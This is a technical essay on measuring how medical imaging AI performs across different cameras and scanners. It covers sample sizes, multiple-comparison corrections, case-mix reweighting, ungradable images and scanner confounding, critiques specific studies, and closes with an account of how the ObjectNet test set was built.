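A perfect score can still have an informative confidence interval. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* (Tomić, Vrabec and colleagues, 2026) also reports a sensitivity of 100%, on 64 diseased eyes, with an interval of 94.4 to 100%. This interval is a little too narrow, because some patients probably contributed both eyes. If the results for a patient's two eyes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ eyes in pairs are equivalent to $n/(1+\rho)$ independent eyes. With a correlation of 0.5, 64 paired eyes are equivalent to about 43 independent ones.

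### How many diseased cases a comparison needs

Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues had calculated their sample size for a single overall sensitivity, not for four separate ones. A comparison between cameras needs its own calculation. Suppose that sensitivity is 90% on one camera and 80% on another, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of diseased cases needed on each camera is

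$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 196 .$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If one patient in ten has the disease, finding 196 diseased cases requires about 1,960 patients per camera, or 7,840 for four cameras. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the gap is squared in the denominator.

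The four-camera study had 34 to 47 diseased eyes per camera. With 40 per camera, the chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% is only about one in four. Sensitivity would have to fall to roughly 65% for the chance of detecting the change to reach 80%. At that level, the system would miss about a third of diseased eyes, a serious problem for a screening program, and a smaller fall could easily have gone unnoticed.

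Testers can save effort by enriching the test set with extra images of known disease. About 22% of the gradable images in the four-camera study had more-than-mild retinopathy, well above the usual rate in screening. Sensitivity and specificity stay valid after enrichment as long as the added cases resemble those that the clinic will see. Adding mostly advanced disease would inflate the measured sensitivity. Aggregate accuracy and the share of positive results that are correct depend on how common the disease is, so the tester has to recalculate them for the real prevalence.

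### Correcting for many comparisons

Four cameras make six pairs, so two measures for each of three conditions (more-than-mild retinopathy, vision-threatening retinopathy and macular swelling) give 36 possible comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm risk of 0.05 by 36, so a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0014. The specificity gaps between Canon and Topcon on one side and Crystal Vue and Zeiss on the other meet this threshold, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less.

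Bonferroni is strict, so it requires more cases. With six comparisons instead of one, the number of diseased cases required in the earlier calculation rises from 196 to about 300 per camera. When the aim is to find leads for further testing, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often a better fit. The tester ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and reports the gaps with the $k$ smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported gaps should be false. André and colleagues used this procedure for the 3,078 tests in their study.

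### Reporting the worst camera

A correction for multiple tests does not correct the estimated size of a gap. The worst camera, like the worst of the discovered groups, tends to look worse than it is. If true sensitivity is 95% on each of four cameras, and each camera has images of 40 diseased eyes, the lowest of the four scores averages about 91%. Topcon's 93.2% is therefore unremarkable, even though it was the lowest of the four. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports the same pattern for the best of several options in randomized experiments, with the largest bias when samples were small and options were nearly tied. Selection also makes intervals less reliable. In *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), which covers subgroups in clinical trials, uncorrected lower bounds for the selected subgroup held only 87 to 92% of the time, less often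 than intended.

The spread across all groups has a similar upward bias, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the sampling variance of the result for group $k$, which is roughly $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$ for a proportion. On average, the observed variance across $K$ groups equals the true variance plus the mean of the sampling variances:

$$E[V_{\text{observed}}] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 .$$

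Subtracting the last term removes the bias, and a negative result counts as zero. Across the four cameras, the correction reduces the observed standard deviation of the sensitivities from 3.2 points to zero, but that of the specificities only from 7.4 to 7.1 points. With four groups, both corrected figures are rough, and the zero doesn't prove that the cameras are equally sensitive, but the contrast is consistent with the tests above.

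The corrected variance also gives a way to adjust the worst camera's score. It moves each camera's result $p_k$ towards the average $m$ of all the cameras, and moves noisy results further:

$$\text{adjusted } p_k = m + \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + \sigma_k^2}\,(p_k - m).$$

Topcon's specificity rises from 86.2% to 87.1%, still far below Zeiss's. All four sensitivities move to the average, 95.2%, because they have no measurable true spread. Adjustments can overshoot, as some of the stronger corrections in *Valuing Winners* did in close contests, so the unadjusted figures and their counts belong in the same table. To get an interval that holds for whichever camera turns out worst, the tester can use 98.75% intervals for all four, which widens Topcon's to 77.6–91.9%.

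An interval for the spread itself is hard to compute accurately. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 cases, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. Bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value, zero, even after the correction above. Bootstrapping adds a second layer of sampling noise, and their method works only when it subtracts both layers. FairLearn, an older tool, reported the gap between the best and worst groups without any measure of uncertainty.

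### One threshold for several cameras

In the earlier example of a camera that takes darker pictures, sensitivity fell while the AUC stayed the same. Specificity usually rises when this happens. Suppose the scores of healthy and diseased eyes follow bell curves of equal width, centred two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. With the same threshold, a camera that lowers every score by half a standard deviation has the same AUC, but a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 93%.

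In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast cancer detector's threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on 3,221 screening cases from a Hologic scanner, then tested the detector on three other makes. The AUC stayed similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. On IMS Giotto scanners, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295, and it rose to 0.651 after they corrected the scores. On Siemens and GE scanners the index barely changed, because the correction raised one measure and lowered the other. A tester who compares only a combined index can therefore miss such a shift.

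Their correction doesn't need diagnoses. It stretches and shifts the new scanner's scores until their distribution matches that of the old scanner's scores, and 250 cases were enough to do this well. But the method relies on the two scanners being used on similar patients. If the new scanner is in a clinic where more patients have cancer, some of the high scores are right, and matching the distributions would lower them.

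Using labelled images to set a separate threshold for each camera avoids that assumption but is again limited by the shortage of diseased cases. Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that having few minority-group images for validation made the choice of models and settings unreliable. Whatever the method, the tester has to set the threshold on different patients from those used to report the final sensitivity.

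It is unclear whether a new threshold would have helped in the four-camera study. For Crystal Vue, the table lists perfect sensitivity and specificity but an AUC of 0.99. If a threshold on the score separated every diseased eye from every healthy one, the AUC would be exactly 1. DRISTi sorts images into three classes, so its decisions may not come from a threshold on the score used to compute the AUC.

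### Images that cannot be graded

Many studies leave out images that are too blurred or dark to grade. This overstates performance on a camera that takes many such images, especially if the eyes it fails to photograph clearly are also the hardest to diagnose. In the hypothetical comparison below, each camera photographs 100 diseased and 900 healthy eyes.

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased: flagged / cleared / ungradable | 90 / 8 / 2 | 76 / 4 / 20 |
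| Healthy: cleared / flagged / ungradable | 820 / 62 / 18 | 760 / 40 / 100 |
| Sensitivity, gradable images only | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity, all images | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Specificity, gradable images only | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Specificity, all images | 91.1% | 84.4% |

Camera B looks better on both sensitivity and specificity only when ungradable images are excluded. The calculation for all images follows the "intention to diagnose" rule that *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends, counting ungradable diseased cases as misses and ungradable healthy cases as false alarms. Camera B's sensitivity is then 76 of 100 instead of 76 of 80, and its specificity is 760 of 900 instead of 760 of 800.

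This requires a diagnosis for the ungradable cases from some other source, such as an eye examination. Without one, the tester can only give a range. Crystal Vue's perfect scores leave out eight ungradable images. If all eight came from diseased eyes, the sensitivity would be 36 of 44, or 82%. If all eight came from healthy eyes, the specificity would be 146 of 154, or 95%. If about two came from diseased eyes, a proportion similar to the rest of the study, the sensitivity would be 95% and the specificity 96%.

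In Liberia the loss was larger and included many of the patients with known diabetes. Sam and colleagues excluded 232 people because an eye condition, usually a dense cataract, prevented adequate photographs, and a further 159 because neither eye was gradable. Of the 80 people with known diabetes who remained after the first exclusion, 28 had no gradable eye. Eight of the other 52 had referable retinopathy. If the disease was equally common among the 28, the analysis left out about four cases, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 91% to 67%. Tomić and colleagues excluded patients with mature cataracts and other obstacles to photography before the test began, so their 100% applies to eyes that are easy to photograph.

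The result also depends on who decides that an image is ungradable. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the AI rejected 20.9% of 4,537 images for retinopathy grading and the human graders rejected 13.1%. The opposite happened in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, where people found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable and the AI graded 46 of those. A system that accepts nearly every image grades some that show too little of the retina. To compare cameras fairly, the tester has to start from the same full list of patients for each camera and report how many images the AI and the graders each rejected.

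Counting every ungradable image as an error can be too harsh. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data. Its estimates stayed close to those from readable scans alone, while the intention-to-diagnose rule gave lower ones. The model estimates how well the test works when it gives a result, but a clinic choosing a camera also needs to know how often its images are ungradable. If the clinic refers everyone whose image is ungradable, camera B's 20 ungradable diseased eyes are still seen by a doctor. Sensitivity for the whole screening process is then 96%, but there are 100 extra referrals of healthy people.

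Both calculations fit in one table. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* reported both for 300 ovarian masses, counting ChatGPT's inconclusive answers as errors in the main analysis and excluding them in a second.

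## Finding out whether the device causes the gap

A camera or scanner usually belongs to one hospital, with its own patients, staff and habits. When a model does worse on images from that machine, the cause may be the machine or any of these, and a narrow confidence interval does not show which. The remedy depends on the cause: a new threshold, retraining or another camera may help if the machine's images are the problem, but a new camera will not close the gap if the machine's patients have milder disease, which is harder to detect.

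### Gaps on held-out devices

An early case comes from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to build a three-dimensional scan of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) used two networks in sequence. The first divided the scan into tissue types, and the second used the resulting map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. Wrong referrals rose steeply on scans from a second type of OCT machine. The researchers then retrained only the first network, on hand-outlined scans from the new machine, and the errors fell back to about their original level.

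This repair also helped locate the fault. The unchanged second network worked on the new machine's patients once it received good maps, so those patients were probably not much harder to diagnose. A model that goes straight from image to answer can't be checked this way because it has no intermediate map.

A more recent drop is harder to explain. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026) built a model to catch labelling errors in pathology archives. It predicts from a small preview image of a microscope slide whether the laboratory preserved the tissue in formalin and paraffin or froze it for a quick examination during surgery. They trained it on 1,200 Leica-scanned slides from a Munich institute and tested it on slides from four sources.

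| Source of the slides | Scanner | Slides tested | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Leica GT450DX | 480 | 89% | 0.94 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection | Leica AT2 | 8,800 | 81% | 0.88 |
| Augsburg | Philips UFS | 695 | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH P1000 | 202 | 50% | 0.72 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% on two equally common classes, but it would also give an AUC of 0.5, so the scores for Regensburg still carried information that the threshold discarded. The study also reports an F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Regensburg supplied 101 slides of each kind, and an F1 of 0.66 with an accuracy of 50% implies that the model put about 97% of each kind in the same class. In Augsburg, 56% of the slides were of the formalin type, so answering "formalin" every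 time would have been as accurate as the model.

A new threshold would probably recover part of the loss. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to an accuracy of about 66% at the best threshold. That would recover 16 of the 39 points lost between Munich and Regensburg. The other 23 points come from worse ranking, which changing the threshold can't fix.

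Thaeter and colleagues attribute the drop to the scanners and suggest differences in colour calibration, optics and how the preview image is made. However, the Philips scanner was only in Augsburg and the 3DHISTECH scanner only in Regensburg, and the hospitals may also differ in how they stain slides, how thickly they cut tissue and which organs they send for freezing. The researchers also used the preview stored in each file if there was one and otherwise shrank the full scan, so the model may have received a different kind of picture from some scanners for reasons unrelated to their optics.

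The public collection gives some evidence that the scanners cause the gap. Its slides also came from outside Munich, but they were scanned on another Leica model, and accuracy fell by only eight points. Still, scanner and hospital change together in every row of the table, so no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. Rescanning a few hundred of the Augsburg slides on the Munich scanner could separate them. If accuracy rose to near 89%, the Philips scanner or its previews would be the cause, and if it stayed near 56%, the slides would be.

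A drop on a held-out device may also be partly specific to one trained model. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a model can perform differently on images from a camera absent from their training data.

### How case mix imitates a device effect

Suppose a system finds 98% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones on each of two devices. Device A is in a hospital where 70% of diseased patients have severe disease, and device B is in a screening clinic where 20% do. Each device photographs 500 diseased patients.

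| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases found | 343 of 350 (98%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| Mild cases found | 120 of 150 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All diseased cases found | 463 of 500 (92.6%) | 418 of 500 (83.6%) |

The nine-point gap in the last row comes entirely from the patients, but with 500 cases per device it is still highly statistically significant.

Reweighting removes it. The tester chooses a reference mix, here device A's, and gives each case on device B the weight

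$$w_s = \frac{\text{share of severity } s \text{ in the reference mix}}{\text{share of severity } s \text{ on device B}} .$$

Severe cases get a weight of 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 and mild cases 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The 98 severe cases found on device B then count as 343, and the 320 mild ones as 120. The total is 463 of 500, or 92.6%, the same as on device A.

Case mix can also hide a device effect. Suppose device C finds 94% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, in a hospital where 90% of diseased patients have severe disease. Its overall sensitivity is 91.6%, one point below device A's, although it finds a smaller share of cases than device A at both severities. Reweighting to device A's case mix lowers device C's sensitivity to 86.8%. Testers therefore need to check the case mix even when devices look equal.

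The result also depends on the reference mix whenever the device effect varies with severity. Devices A and C differ by 5.8 points in a population with 70% severe disease and by 8.8 points in one with 20%. It makes sense to use the mix found where the system will be used, and to publish the figures for each severity so that others can apply their own mix.

Reweighting needs enough cases of each kind. If device B had photographed only five patients with severe disease, those five would carry 70% of the weight, and a single miss would lower the estimate by 14 points. If it had photographed none, there would be no severe cases to reweight.

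The severity grades must also come from a source other than the camera being tested. A camera that blurs small haemorrhages makes some moderate disease look mild, and graders who see only its photographs will record it as mild. Reweighting on those grades would then attribute part of the camera's effect to differences between patients. For the same reason, testers should not adjust for image quality when measuring whether a camera causes errors. The camera could cause errors by producing poor images, and the adjustment would remove an effect they want to measure.

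The same calculation applies to specificity, because "healthy" groups vary too. If we knew how many eyes with mild retinopathy each camera photographed in the four-camera study of retinal photographs, we could calculate how much of the large gap in specificity the cameras could have caused.

### When group differences mislead

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which differences between groups produce performance gaps and which adjustments remove them. They studied groups of people, such as racial groups, but much of the reasoning also applies to cameras. They started with an ideal model that gives the true probability of disease for every input. Even this model was not guaranteed to perform equally well in every group in any of the situations they analysed, so a gap alone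 doesn't show that a model is badly made.

In one situation, called label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on two identical cameras. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, accuracy is 85%, and 82% of the positive results are correct. In a screening programme where one patient in ten has it, accuracy is 81%, and only 33% of the positive results are correct. Comparing the two groups' diseased patients with each other, and their healthy patients with each other, removes the gap.

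However, this works only if the model cannot distinguish the groups. If it can identify images from the specialist clinic's camera, it can learn to give them higher scores because that clinic's patients are more often ill. Sensitivity will then be higher and specificity lower at that clinic, even if the two cameras take equally good pictures.

In a presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different. A camera that blurs small lesions produces such a shift, and so does a clinic whose patients have milder disease, so comparing sensitivities cannot distinguish a device effect from case mix. To separate them, the tester needs to know who has the disease and also its severity, or have some other record of what differs between the patients.

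Pfohl and colleagues suggest a reweighting that runs in the opposite direction to the one above. Instead of giving device B the case mix of device A, it gives the whole test set the case mix of the group in question. If $m_i$ is the result for case $i$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error) and $V_i$ is the feature to adjust for, then

$$M_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = P(\text{group } a \mid V_i), \qquad T_a = (\text{average result in group } a) - M_a .$$

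A $T_a$ of zero means the feature accounts for the group's difference from the rest. In the example with devices A and B, 100 of the 450 severe cases and 400 of the 550 mild ones came from device B, so the weights are 0.22 for severe cases and 0.73 for mild ones. The weighted sensitivity over both devices is 83.6%, the same as device B's, so $T_a$ is zero. Without the weights, it would have been 88.1%.

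The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on two tasks from a US census survey, predicting income and predicting enrolment in public health insurance, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. Recorded features such as age or education explained more of the differences between groups in the income task than in the insurance task.

When comparing devices, it is safer to choose a $V$ that contains facts about the patients, such as severity and age, than one that captures everything in the image, such as an embedding. Images from different scanners are often easy to tell apart. If $V$ captures those differences, the weight is close to 1 for every image from the scanner in question and close to 0 for all others, so the method compares the scanner with itself. $T_a$ will then be near zero whatever the cause of the gap. Pfohl and colleagues describe this as a special case in which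 the groups are separable, and note that adjusting for the inputs then appears to explain any difference.

A result of zero does not show that the model works equally well for both groups of patients either. Suppose the model detects mild cases poorly because its developer trained it on few of them. Reweighting by severity would still remove the gap between devices A and B, even though more training data might have helped device B's patients most. The method can also fail if a case's diagnosis affects whether it enters the test set, for example if one clinic stores only the images of patients it refers. The tester then has to make explicit assumptions about how cases were selected.

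### When the model recognizes the hospital

A device can also make a model look better than it is. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley et al., 2019) studied networks that detect hip fractures on X-rays. The X-rays also contained information about which scanner had made them and how the hospital had handled the patient. When fracture patients were compared with controls who were similar in these respects, the image model did no better than chance, so much of its apparent accuracy had come from differences between the original two groups other than the fracture.

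Suppose an emergency department's scanner takes 80% of the X-rays with a fracture and 20% of those without one, and a second scanner takes the rest. A model that recognizes only the scanner, and answers "fracture" for every image from the emergency department, has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and a pooled AUC of 0.80. Its AUC is 0.50 within either scanner's images, because it gives all of them the same score. Calculating the AUC separately for each scanner therefore reveals that the model can't recognize fractures, which the pooled AUC hides.

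A correlation between scanner and disease in the training data also makes results on a held-out device harder to interpret. A model that used the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis can't do so on a new machine, so its accuracy falls even if the new images are just as clear. The drop comes from the spurious correlation, although it looks like a fault in the new device. Matching diseased and healthy patients within each device, in both the training and test sets, avoids this problem.

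### The same slides on six scanners

The most direct way to separate the device's effect from the patient's is to image the same thing on several devices. This is easy with glass slides. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners from five manufacturers. They tested five pathology foundation models, large networks that turn pieces of a slide into lists of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a small classifier on each model's output to predict whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of treatment.

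If $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's outputs for specimen $m$ across the six scanners, their measure of scanner sensitivity is

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|} .$$

On the 224 test specimens, the outputs for one specimen typically varied by 32% to 45% of their average size, although the tissue was identical. Rescanning at half the magnification on one of the scanners changed the outputs much less, by 12% to 17%.

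The researchers then added a training step, ScanGen, that makes representations of the same specimen from different scanners more alike and those of different specimens from the same scanner less alike. This reduced the variation for all five models, by 8% to 69%. The AUC for the mutation also rose for every model, by 0.01 to 0.03. Gains this small on 224 specimens could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reducing the scanner's influence lowered accuracy.

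The benefit of this step grew with the number of scanners and levelled off at five, though three were enough to improve agreement on all six by 27%. Variety also mattered, as the pair of Leica scanners appeared most often in the least successful combinations. This suggests that two models from one manufacturer are a weak test of whether a system can cope with new devices.

The study does not show how much any scanner harms diagnosis, because it reports neither the AUC for individual scanners nor how often a specimen's predicted mutation status changed. Its measure of variation is also hard to interpret, because it divides by the average output. The outputs are logits, which are zero at a probability of 50%. Outputs of 2.0 and 2.2 give a value of 0.05, while outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.5, although both pairs differ by 0.2. A few specimens with outputs near zero can therefore dominate the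 measure's average across specimens, and a method can lower that average by moving all outputs away from zero without improving agreement between scanners.

A more useful report would give, for each pair of scanners, the number of specimens that the model got right only on the first and the number it got right only on the second. McNemar's test compares these two counts and ignores specimens with the same result on both scanners. It usually needs far fewer patients than a comparison of separate groups. Suppose the model detects 90% of diseased cases on one scanner and 80% on another, with 12% detected only on the first and 2% only on the second. Scanning about 108 diseased patients on both scanners gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using different patients for each scanner would require 392 in total.

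Scanning the same slides on different scanners isolates the scanner's effect very well, but it leaves out differences that arise before scanning. A hospital that buys a system will have its own stains and tissue preparation as well as its own scanner, so the total drop in performance may be larger. Software upgrades on mammography machines allow a similar comparison without additional scans, since the machine and clinic stay the same, although the patients before and after the upgrade differ.

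### A phantom on 13 CT scanners

Repeated CT scans would expose patients to radiation for no medical benefit, so researchers use a phantom, an object that imitates the body. In *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) used one copied from a real patient's scan and printed on paper with iodine ink. They scanned it at eight Swiss institutions on 13 machines from four manufacturers, keeping the radiation dose the same and matching the other settings as closely as the machines allowed. The phantom's liver has six marked regions: two cysts, a metastasis, a benign growth of blood vessels and two areas of normal tissue.

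The task was to identify which of the four tissue types a small block of the image showed. The researchers used leave-one-scanner-out testing: they tested on each of the 13 scanners in turn, using no training images from that scanner. For each of three ways of turning an image into numbers, they compared training on one other scanner with training on all 12 others.

| Image features | Accuracy, one training scanner | Accuracy, 12 training scanners |
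|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed measures of texture and shape | 92.0% | 98.6% |
| Small convolutional network | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| SwinUNETR, a larger pretrained network | 81.9% | 98.5% |

With 12 scanners in the training set, testing on an unseen scanner caused few errors. SwinUNETR reached 99.8% when the test scanner had supplied training images, only 1.3 points more than when it had not. Yet the scans formed clear clusters by manufacturer on a two-dimensional map of the image features. By contrast, UNI, one of five models tested by Carloni and colleagues, seemed unaffected by the scanner on a similar map, but its outputs varied across scanners about as much as those of the other models. Such maps are popular in papers on scanner differences, but neither study supports using them to predict whether accuracy will drop.

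The high accuracies are weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on new patients, because the training and test images show the same six pieces of printed tissue. The researchers also used the same preset positions for the image blocks in every scan. A classifier therefore had to recognize metastases it had already seen, with only the scanner changed, whereas in a hospital both would be new. The task was also so easy that most scores were close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences between scanners to appear.

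"Unseen" also overstates how new the test scanners were. Two Siemens models each appear twice in the list of 13 machines, at different institutions. When one of these four machines was the test scanner, the 12 training machines included another of the same model. For every other test scanner, the training set included at least one machine from the same manufacturer. Leaving out a whole manufacturer at a time would be a harder test, and closer to the situation of a hospital whose brand of scanner the developer never used.

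Finally, the researchers matched the scanners' settings, which differ between real hospitals. They compared pairs of scans of the phantom using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Scans from different machines at the same dose scored between 0.93 and 0.99. On one Philips machine, reducing the dose from 14 to 1 milligray lowered the score to 0.48. Such a low dose is extreme, but the result shows that settings can change an image more than the make of scanner does. All the accuracy figures come from a single dose of 10 milligray, so they don't show how well the classifiers would perform at other settings.

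### Training sets of equal size

In the phantom study, training on 12 scanners instead of one also meant training on about 12 times as many images, so the variety of scanners may not explain all of the improvement. Similarly, a model may do badly on a rare device because the device's images look different or because the model was trained on too few of them.

The prostate analysis in *A4-MR* tried to separate the scanner's effect from other causes of the gap. It covers 718 magnetic resonance studies from GE and Siemens scanners, with tissue samples confirming whether each patient had clinically significant cancer. The researchers trained a small classifier on the output of each of five pretrained models, which they left unchanged. All five were 9 to 10 AUC points worse on GE studies than on Siemens studies. Classifiers trained only on GE studies lost 10 to 18 points on Siemens studies.

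To check whether the amount of data was responsible, the researchers trained a classifier on a mixture of GE and Siemens studies the same size as the Siemens-only training set. It did as well as the Siemens-only classifier, and they concluded that the difference between the scanners mattered, not the size of the training set. The comparison supports this only in part. Replacing some Siemens studies with GE ones did no harm, but that does not directly explain why training on GE studies alone worked so poorly, especially if there were fewer of them. A closer comparison would be to cut the Siemens training set to the number of GE studies and see whether the classifier still did better on Siemens patients.

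In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers used the A4-MR model to find the prostate in each scan, cropped the scan to it, and ran the model again on the crop. The gap between GE and Siemens fell to 1.8 AUC points, and the loss from training on one manufacturer's scans and testing on the other's fell to 1.0 point. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

Cropping doesn't change the patients or their cancers. If the patients scanned on GE machines had merely had tumours that were harder to see, most of the gap should have remained after cropping. So something outside the prostate was probably misleading the model, which might be the field of view, the noise at the edges of the image or the surrounding anatomy. The field of view and the noise may depend as much on how a hospital sets up its examinations as on who made the scanner, and the anatomy is a feature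 of the patients. The experiment therefore points to a part of the image but doesn't prove that the manufacturer is the cause.

The result comes from one private data set, and the cropping was tested on one model. The 1.8-point difference was not significant, but with 718 studies in all, the true gap could still be several points. The researchers also worked for GE Healthcare, which makes one of the two brands, when they did the study. Cropping still takes little enough effort to try on any gap between devices, if the tester knows where in the image the disease should be.

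### Changing only the image

If the look of the images causes a gap, making one camera's images look like another's should close it. This test needs no new patients and no retraining. Only the images change, so any difference in accuracy must come from altering them.

In *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) photographed both eyes of 367 patients at an eye hospital in southern India with two cameras, a portable Optain and a desktop Topcon. Having pictures of the same eyes from both cameras made their data good for such a test. A network called SCR-Net then converted all the photographs to a common style. It had been trained on desktop-camera images from another collection, which included no pictures from either camera. The researchers trained a second network in three ways to grade the retinopathy.

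| Training images for the grading network | Optain, original | Optain, converted | Topcon, original | Topcon, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | not tested | 77.8% | not tested |
| Converted | not tested | 69.7% | not tested | 78.2% |
| Both | not tested | 79.2% | not tested | 79.1% |

The researchers conclude that converting the images makes grading more consistent across cameras. But the table has no result for the original network on converted images, which would test the effect of the images alone. Both the training set and the test images changed between the first row and the third, so the improvement on Optain photographs, from 75.9% to 79.2%, might come entirely from training on more varied pictures. Running a network trained on both kinds of image on the original photographs would have tested this, but the table doesn't include that result either. When training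 and testing both used only converted images, accuracy on the Optain fell by six points, and the researchers suggest that the training images were then too uniform.

There was also little to restore, because the two cameras differed by only 1.9 points before any conversion, or about 11 of the 555 pairs of photographs gradable on both cameras. The final improvement of 3.3 points is about 18 photographs. Every eye appears on both cameras and in all three rows, so McNemar's test could have shown whether such differences were more than chance, but the study gives only separate confidence intervals, which overlap. The analysis also leaves out the 24% of pairs with at least one ungradable photograph, where a portable camera may have its greatest disadvantage. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Optain Health, which makes the portable camera.

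Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on brain scans in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*. They trained a network to outline bright spots in the brain's white matter, using unaltered scans from one centre. Without changing the network, they tested it on scans from two other centres, both unaltered and converted to the training centre's style. They repeated this for all six combinations of training and test centre and for three conversion methods. Their own method generally maintained or improved accuracy. The two older methods made it substantially worse in several combinations, mainly because they failed to reproduce the right appearance for scans from unfamiliar centres.

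The result of such a test depends on the conversion method as well as the scanner. If accuracy recovers, the look of the images probably caused the gap. If it doesn't, the scanner could still be the cause, because the conversion may have failed or erased signs of disease.

Better accuracy after conversion doesn't always mean that the scanner was the problem, either. In another experiment, Avci and colleagues trained classifiers for Alzheimer's disease on Siemens scans and tested them on GE scans. Classifiers that used anatomical maps with the scanner's contrast removed had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.65, against 0.60 for those that used the raw scans, but the difference was not significant. The maps also improved results by about 12% when the training and test scans came from the same scanner, where there was no gap between devices, so they may have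 helped because they were easier to learn from.

The same researchers also used a collection of "travelling heads", volunteers who had brain scans at several sites. A classifier correctly identified the site from the scan 79% of the time before conversion and 42% afterwards. Although conversion removed most of the visible trace of the site, it did not improve a second model's estimates of the volunteers' ages, which were wrong by 8.8 years on average before conversion and 8.9 years after it.

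## How ObjectNet-style test sets are built

Web photographs show each kind of object with its usual backgrounds and angles, just as each hospital scanner's images show that hospital's patients. People post pictures that look good, so teapots tend to appear from the side and dogs from the front. *OOWL500* (Leung, Ho and colleagues, 2021) points out that a test set without dogs seen from behind can't show whether a classifier fails on them. ObjectNet addressed this by paying people to take new photographs to order.

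### From 420 household objects to 50,000 photographs

To build ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) started from a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move (such as beds), unsafe, private, alive or confusingly defined, and another 52 that few homes contain, such as golf clubs. That left 313 classes.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, took the photos at home with their own phones. Each worker saw ten kinds of object and chose one they owned, or asked for ten more. The software offered rarer objects more often to keep the class sizes similar. It described each object in one to four words but showed no example picture, because workers might have looked for an object resembling it. Only forks and spoons came with rough sketches.

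The software then gave the worker three random instructions: one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. It showed the rotation with a box that had labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and turned from its normal position into the required one. The box stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object with it. Workers posed objects to within about 20 degrees of the required rotation.

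5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the researchers checked each one by hand and removed about 48% of them. In 23% of the images, a worker without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. 20% came from centres where many workers shared the same backgrounds, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some images had more than one problem. The reviewers rejected only clear violations, since a stricter rule might have removed valid images that were hard to recognize.

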